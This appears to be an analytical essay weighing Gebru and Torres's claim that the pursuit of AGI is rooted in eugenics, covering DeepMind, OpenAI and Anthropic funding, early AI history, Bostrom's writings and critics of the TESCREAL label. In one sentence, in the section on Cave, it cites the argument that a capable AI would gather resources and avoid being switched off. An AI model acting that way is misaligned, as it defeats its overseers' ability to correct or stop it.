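Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the explicit aim of building general AI. Few investors took it seriously at the time. Hassabis and Legg used the Singularity Institute's annual conference to approach Peter Thiel, who was funding the institute. Thiel's investment firm became an early backer, as did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also gave money to the institute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

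This is the best evidence that the movement affected the course of AI, because an investor who believes in an unpopular project matters most when nobody else will pay for it. But it is evidence only about who made the companies possible, since founders often take money from people whose philosophy they don't share. Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy, a computer game designer and a neuroscientist, had his own reasons to be curious about intelligence.

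Gebru describes what happened next as a rivalry. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. She said Musk "panics" whenever he cannot control a company trying to build AGI, so he helped start OpenAI in 2015. After Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and Gebru said he announced his own company, xAI, the next day. In fact, he had registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared.

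The pattern she describes is real, but it points to a motive other than eugenics. A billionaire who is determined to keep Google from controlling a powerful technology might behave the same way without having heard of Huxley.

Anthropic had closer financial ties to effective altruism. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round. Gebru said at the 2023 event that most of its money had come from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he earned money to give it away. That was true in 2022, when his companies had supplied about $500 million of the roughly $700 million Anthropic had raised. Google and Amazon later invested several billion dollars.

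In the reference entry, Torres draws a stronger conclusion than in the 2024 paper, writing that the race to build AGI "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The history of the companies supports the narrower claim that people with transhumanist hopes and fears helped to start the race when few others would, and that large companies with ordinary commercial motives then paid for most of it.

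### The goal before the name

The main historical objection is that AI researchers wanted general machine intelligence decades before Goertzel's circle existed. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They planned to study language, abstract concepts and machines that would improve themselves.

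A few years later, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet take that action, it made the missing condition a new goal and started again. The same procedure worked for proofs in logic and for puzzles, although a programmer first had to describe each problem in a suitable form. The program was far from general in practice, but its name and design show that its makers wanted one method that could solve many kinds of problems.

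In 1976 Newell and Simon argued that any machine that can store and manipulate symbols in the right way has the means for "general intelligent action". By this they meant intelligence as broad as people's. Their description is very close to current definitions of AGI, and they published it about 26 years before Legg suggested the name.

Even the idea of a superintelligent machine, which transhumanists adopted, has a separate source. In his history, Bostrom credits the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build an improved version, which could build another, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires no assumption about heredity or human breeding.

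Wang gives the history behind his remark that many AGI researchers consider AGI the original AI. He says researchers turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard, and that interest in general systems revived between about 2004 and 2007. The work of the 1950s and 1970s supports his account, though he has an obvious reason to give his field a distinguished ancestry.

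His account is also consistent with transhumanist influence on the revival. General AI had become nearly taboo, and he says the books that restored optimism included *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil. Minsky, who had helped to write the Dartmouth proposal, also published a book in those years and served as a scientific adviser to Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. So the old AI and the newer movement did overlap, but Minsky had been working on general intelligence for three decades before an organised transhumanist movement existed.

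### Gebru's replies

Gebru answers this objection by saying that she had long heard eugenicist undertones in AI, from McCarthy onwards. The only support she gave for this at the Truthdig event was to call California a "mecca of eugenics".

Gebru did not quote McCarthy or name the writers who had traced the undertones to him. The Dartmouth proposal does not rank people or discuss their heredity. McCarthy grew up in Los Angeles and later taught at Stanford, and California sterilised about 20,000 people, more than any other American state, but living there is not evidence that he held eugenic beliefs. Evidence about what he and his colleagues believed might still support her. She seems to have thought the case from early AI was weaker than the case from Goertzel.

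Her other answer is that the bundle merged late with deep learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. She named Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as one link. Gebru recalled that about ten years earlier many AI researchers had laughed at Musk's warnings about AI. Torres, speaking as a former longtermist, remembered how hard it had been to persuade people like Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously.

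If that is right, AI researchers did not get the idea of general machine intelligence from transhumanism. They already had it, along with most of the technique. Eugenics could then be the source only through some earlier route, such as the undertones that Gebru mentioned but did not document.

A weaker version of the claim about motive still holds. People can adopt an old goal for new reasons, and a movement that arrives late can still decide which projects get money. Gebru's account of a merger is compatible with transhumanists having turned a neglected research aim into a race between companies. In that case, however, transhumanists brought their values to the pursuit of AGI after it had begun, so "rooted in" is misleading.

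The merger also brought in people who do not want the race. Gebru said that Bengio became a "full-blown Doomer" after talking to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter. She counts both fear of AGI and hope for it as part of the same ideology. Bengio's new fears may well have come from Tegmark's circle, but they led him to ask for a pause. They cannot explain the decades he had already spent on deep learning.

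## Evidence about present attitudes, and whether origins matter

Even if historians agreed with Gebru and Torres about every step from Galton to Goertzel, a critic could object that the history is irrelevant to AGI today. Judging a view true, false or bad only by its origin is the genetic fallacy. Every scientist who calculates a correlation uses a tool that Galton introduced, and nobody rejects the result for that reason.

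*Against TESCREALISM*, a 2023 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes this objection with two examples. The blogger writes that, by Gebru and Torres's reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The other example is John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, who supported a form of eugenics. Few people would reject Rawls's theory, and everything later philosophers built on it, for that reason.

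Both examples work only if the later person or theory has abandoned the eugenics. Gebru and Torres say that the movement to build AGI has not. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they make three claims: the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in that movement, they persist "as a result" of its roots, and they are "resulting in systems that harm marginalized groups".

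If Gebru and Torres are right, they do not commit the genetic fallacy. But the history then matters less than it first seemed to. Racism among AI developers would be objectionable wherever it came from, so good evidence of it would support the objection without any appeal to Galton or Huxley. The history would be a reason to look for such attitudes, and might help to explain them.

### Bostrom, Murray and IQ

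Torres set out much of the evidence in a January 2023 Truthdig article, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. The article opens with an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. He wrote that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most listeners would take such a remark.

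Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after learning that Torres had the email. He repudiated what he had written and called the slur repulsive. He said that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was not his area, and that he would leave the debate to others. Torres finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996. The apology doesn't establish that, since a person with no settled opinion might also have declined to answer. Still, Bostrom didn't reject the claim in the apology, which was the obvious place to do so.

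Bostrom's academic work is better evidence than one email, because he wrote it for publication over many years. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, he listed "dysgenic pressures" as one such risk. If less intellectually talented people kept having more children, he wrote, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Early eugenicists had the same fear. Torres doesn't mention that Bostrom then played the risk down, writing that IQ scores had been rising and that other developments would overtake such a slow process.

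Bostrom came back to the subject in a 2017 chapter, where he and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. In a 2014 paper, Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of selecting embryos for intelligence could raise IQ by up to 130 points. This estimate is not a recommendation, but its subject is close to Galton's interest in breeding for talent.

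In 2012, someone asked Yudkowsky how he would design a eugenics programme. He outlined one in ten parts, which began with buying textbooks on animal breeding and included cash bonuses for parents whose children were likely to be valuable to society. Torres accepts that this was a fictional exercise, not a serious proposal, but takes it as a sign of how comfortable the community is with eugenics. The outline shows that Yudkowsky was willing to discuss eugenics in public, but not that he wanted such a programme.

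Several of Torres's other examples involve Charles Murray, the co-author of *The Bell Curve*:

- Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures from *The Bell Curve* for a chapter linking IQ to poverty, crime and dependence on welfare.
- Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many Rationalists admire, has publicly aligned himself with Murray. In an email that later leaked, he wrote that "human biodiversity" was "probably partially correct". The phrase refers to the view that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons.
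- The podcaster Sam Harris defended Murray's work on race. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, later used Harris's praise to promote a book.

Alexander's email is by far the strongest of these, because he stated a belief and didn't expect the public to read it. Citing *The Bell Curve* for the link between IQ and poverty does not commit Sandberg and Savulescu to Murray's views about race. MacAskill's use of an endorsement is poor evidence of his views on the subject.

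Torres also quotes Zoe Cremer, a prominent critic of effective altruism, who says its members introduce one another as smart, revere a few people for their intellect, and have sometimes asked about IQ in surveys. Cremer describes everyday habits, so her account is a better guide to what is common than a remark by one leader. But mathematicians and chess players prize intelligence too. Prizing intelligence becomes eugenic only when people also think that it is largely inherited and that those with more of it should have more children.

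### How far the quotations go

Torres acknowledges that some effective altruists and longtermists do not hold these views, but claims that some of the movement's most influential members express, promote or at least tolerate them. The article supports that claim for several of the people it names.

The article does not show that the attitudes are widespread. At the Truthdig event, Torres described it as a catalogue of "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". A writer could collect a dozen such quotations from a movement of 10,000 people whether 100 or 5,000 of them held these views.

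Quotations can also make a view look rarer than it is. Alexander asked his correspondent never to tell anyone what he had written, so others who agree with him may be keeping quiet. To find out how common the attitudes are, researchers would need to survey a broad sample of these communities anonymously, along with a comparison group such as other software engineers. Torres's article has no such data. Bentham's Bulldog gives one survey figure, that 72 percent of effective altruists are on the left or centre-left, but political affiliation is a poor substitute because people on the left have also defended eugenics, as the communist J. B. S. Haldane did.

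The evidence about toleration is mixed. Torres complains that effective altruists made "not a peep" about a 1985 book in which Peter Singer, one of the movement's leading philosophers, and a co-author argued that some severely disabled infants should be killed. But Bostrom's email drew criticism. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* condemned his words "unequivocally", and a post on the movement's forum that March called on him to step down as director of his Oxford institute. Some members of the Extropian list had already objected in 1996.

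Huxley's own views also count against the claim that these attitudes come from transhumanism's eugenic roots. Torres notes that he decided in the 1930s that eugenicists should reject racism, so the racism on the Extropian list was not simply his legacy. A more likely source is *The Bell Curve*, which caused an enormous public controversy when it came out two years before Bostrom's email. The book relied partly on psychologists whom the Pioneer Fund had supported. Eugenics may therefore have influenced what Bostrom wrote, but through intelligence testing rather than Huxley.

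The quotations certainly don't show that discriminatory attitudes shape AI systems. Most of the people Torres quotes are philosophers and writers who don't build such systems. Biased systems are also common where nobody is pursuing AGI, as Gebru's own best-known research shows. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs were wrong up to 34.7 percent of the time for darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men. These programs were built for a narrow task, and training data with too few dark-skinned faces is a more likely cause of their errors than anyone's beliefs about the future.

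### Intelligence as a way of ranking people

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, has a different argument for why the past still matters, and it doesn't depend on the TESCREAL bundle or on what any particular person believes. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, published in 2020, he describes how people used the concept of intelligence to justify the power of men over women, of colonisers over the colonised, and of white people over everyone else. He suggests that this history may affect AI in five ways:

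- People discussing AI may treat intelligence as more valuable than it is.
- That attitude may make the technology industry less diverse.
- Some hopes for AI may repeat an old ideal of mastering nature through technology.
- Because people associate intelligence with the professional class, they may worry about the wrong effects of AI.
- Because they associate intelligence with dominance, they may be too ready to fear a superintelligent machine.

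The last suggestion is the most relevant to AGI. People who have long believed that the clever are entitled to rule may expect a cleverer machine to rule them. That could help explain why the fear of an AI takeover appeals to some people, but it would not show that the fear is mistaken. The usual argument for it is that a capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. That argument does not assume that intelligence gives anyone a right to rule.

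Cave's argument concerns the idea of machine intelligence more than the motive for building it. An engineer with no interest in transhumanism could absorb these assumptions along with the word "intelligence", so the argument could apply to John McCarthy or Geoffrey Hinton as easily as to Goertzel. It is hard to test because almost everyone in AI uses the word. Cave presents the five effects as possibilities.

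### Objections to the bundle

Several critics object to treating the seven movements as one. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), points to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres count as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Brennan is a Rationalist and was writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

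Brennan also thinks the label is partly right. The two men can have this argument only because they agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly assumes that anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

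Torres answered this kind of objection in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). "Family disputes can be vicious," Torres said, but the people in them share almost everything else. Torres counts effective accelerationists as part of the same family. They want rapid, unregulated AI development, and their movement began partly as a mockery of effective altruism. In Torres's view, the two sides disagree about timing, since many effective altruists think society is not yet ready for superintelligence, but both want to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies.

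Brennan told the same reporter that the disagreement is about more than timing. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. Brennan also joked that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran, conceding that the two sides are somewhat alike.

Torres's reply works as a defence of the label, because the shared beliefs are real and Brennan lists them. But none of them concerns race, heredity or who should have children, so the family resemblance doesn't help show that eugenic attitudes are common to the whole bundle. Timing also matters when the question is what drives the race to build AGI, since Yudkowsky wants governments to stop that race.

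The two also disagree about whether transhumanists want humanity to die out. Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species. Brennan calls Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death people" they have ever met. The history of eugenics can't settle whether a computer copy of a person, with the same memories and personality, would still be that person, and much of this disagreement depends on the answer. If the copy would be someone else, uploading everyone would replace them rather than save them.

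James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the left. They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of these philosophies and of the billionaires who like them, but they call the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory. They argue that it lumps together incompatible ideas and ignores each movement's progressive wing. Hughes is a transhumanist who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, so he knows that wing well and has a stake in defending it.

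"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a label for the paper, because a conspiracy requires people who know what they are doing, and Gebru and Torres accept that many people building AGI may not notice their closeness to the TESCREAL bundle. The criticism is fairer of Torres's looser definition of a TESCREAList, which requires links to only two of the movements.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar complaint, joking that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. One man's acquaintances are weak evidence, and Goertzel, the best-known modern cosmist, did work for a time at Yudkowsky's institute. But if the head of LessWrong has never met a cosmist, cosmism can't be a large part of what Rationalists talk about.

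Murilo Vilaça, a Brazilian researcher, criticises Torres's use of evidence in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), a response to Torres's 2025 article on superintelligence and extinction. He objects that Torres draws conclusions about what transhumanists think from two texts by Bostrom, which he says would not be enough to establish even Bostrom's own position. He calls this the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of some members of a group is true of the whole group.

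Gebru and Torres drew on many more sources for the TESCREAL paper, so the complaint about two texts doesn't apply to it. The worry about generalising still applies, because a dozen shocking quotations can't show how widespread an attitude is.

Vilaça also criticises Torres for attaching the word "eugenics" to whatever Torres is attacking, and he has a personal reason for this complaint. He and Andrea Lavazza had argued in a paper that if extinction were certain and close, creating silicon-based successors to carry on some of what is valuable in humanity would be better than doing nothing. Torres cited the paper as an exploration of "digital eugenics", and elsewhere wrote that digital eugenicists want to do away with biology altogether. Lavazza and Vilaça did not propose this. Their scenario involves neither heredity nor a choice between superior and inferior people, so calling it eugenics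 stretches the word to cover any successor to humanity.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who studies AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores parts of the history of AI that don't fit it. He also said scholars have hardly engaged with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them.

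Torres replied that the concept is fairly new, that writers are increasingly using it, and that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres added that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful, dangerous and often racist. This is a reasonable answer about tone, but it doesn't address the more serious charge of missing history. An account of why people want AGI also has to explain why researchers wanted it in the 1950s.

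### Criticism of AGI without the ancestry

A critic can reject AGI as a goal without saying anything about eugenics. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, for example, agrees with much of Gebru and Torres's conclusion but not with how they treat AGI. In 2024 he and two colleagues warned that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk making AGI seem more uniform than it is. Different definitions rest on different political and ethical assumptions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and Hendrycks and colleagues define it by the abilities of a well-educated adult, while Goertzel hoped for something that would leave humanity behind. Someone could find a eugenic motive in one of these projects but not in the others.

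A year later, Blili-Hamelin and a larger group published *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). One of the group was Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- Researchers who use the same word may wrongly believe that they agree on what they are trying to build.
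- A vague target encourages bad science, because nobody can say clearly what result would count against a claim.
- People may treat AGI as a purely technical aim and overlook the value judgements in it.
- A goal may win out through money, fashion or luck when it has little merit of its own.
- The promise of a general system lets developers put off decisions about what it is for.
- A field that takes one goal for granted tends to shut out people and disciplines with other ideas.

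They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue several goals by several methods, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. The recommendation to be specific is close to Gebru and Torres's advice, but it does not depend on Huxley having written about transhumanism.

A defender of AGI can answer that the vague goal has been productive. Large language models now translate, write software and do mathematics, tasks for which researchers used to build separate systems. That is a good reply to the charge that generality is a poor research strategy, but a weaker one to the complaint about postponed decisions, since someone still has to decide what such a system should be used for and test whether it is safe for that use.
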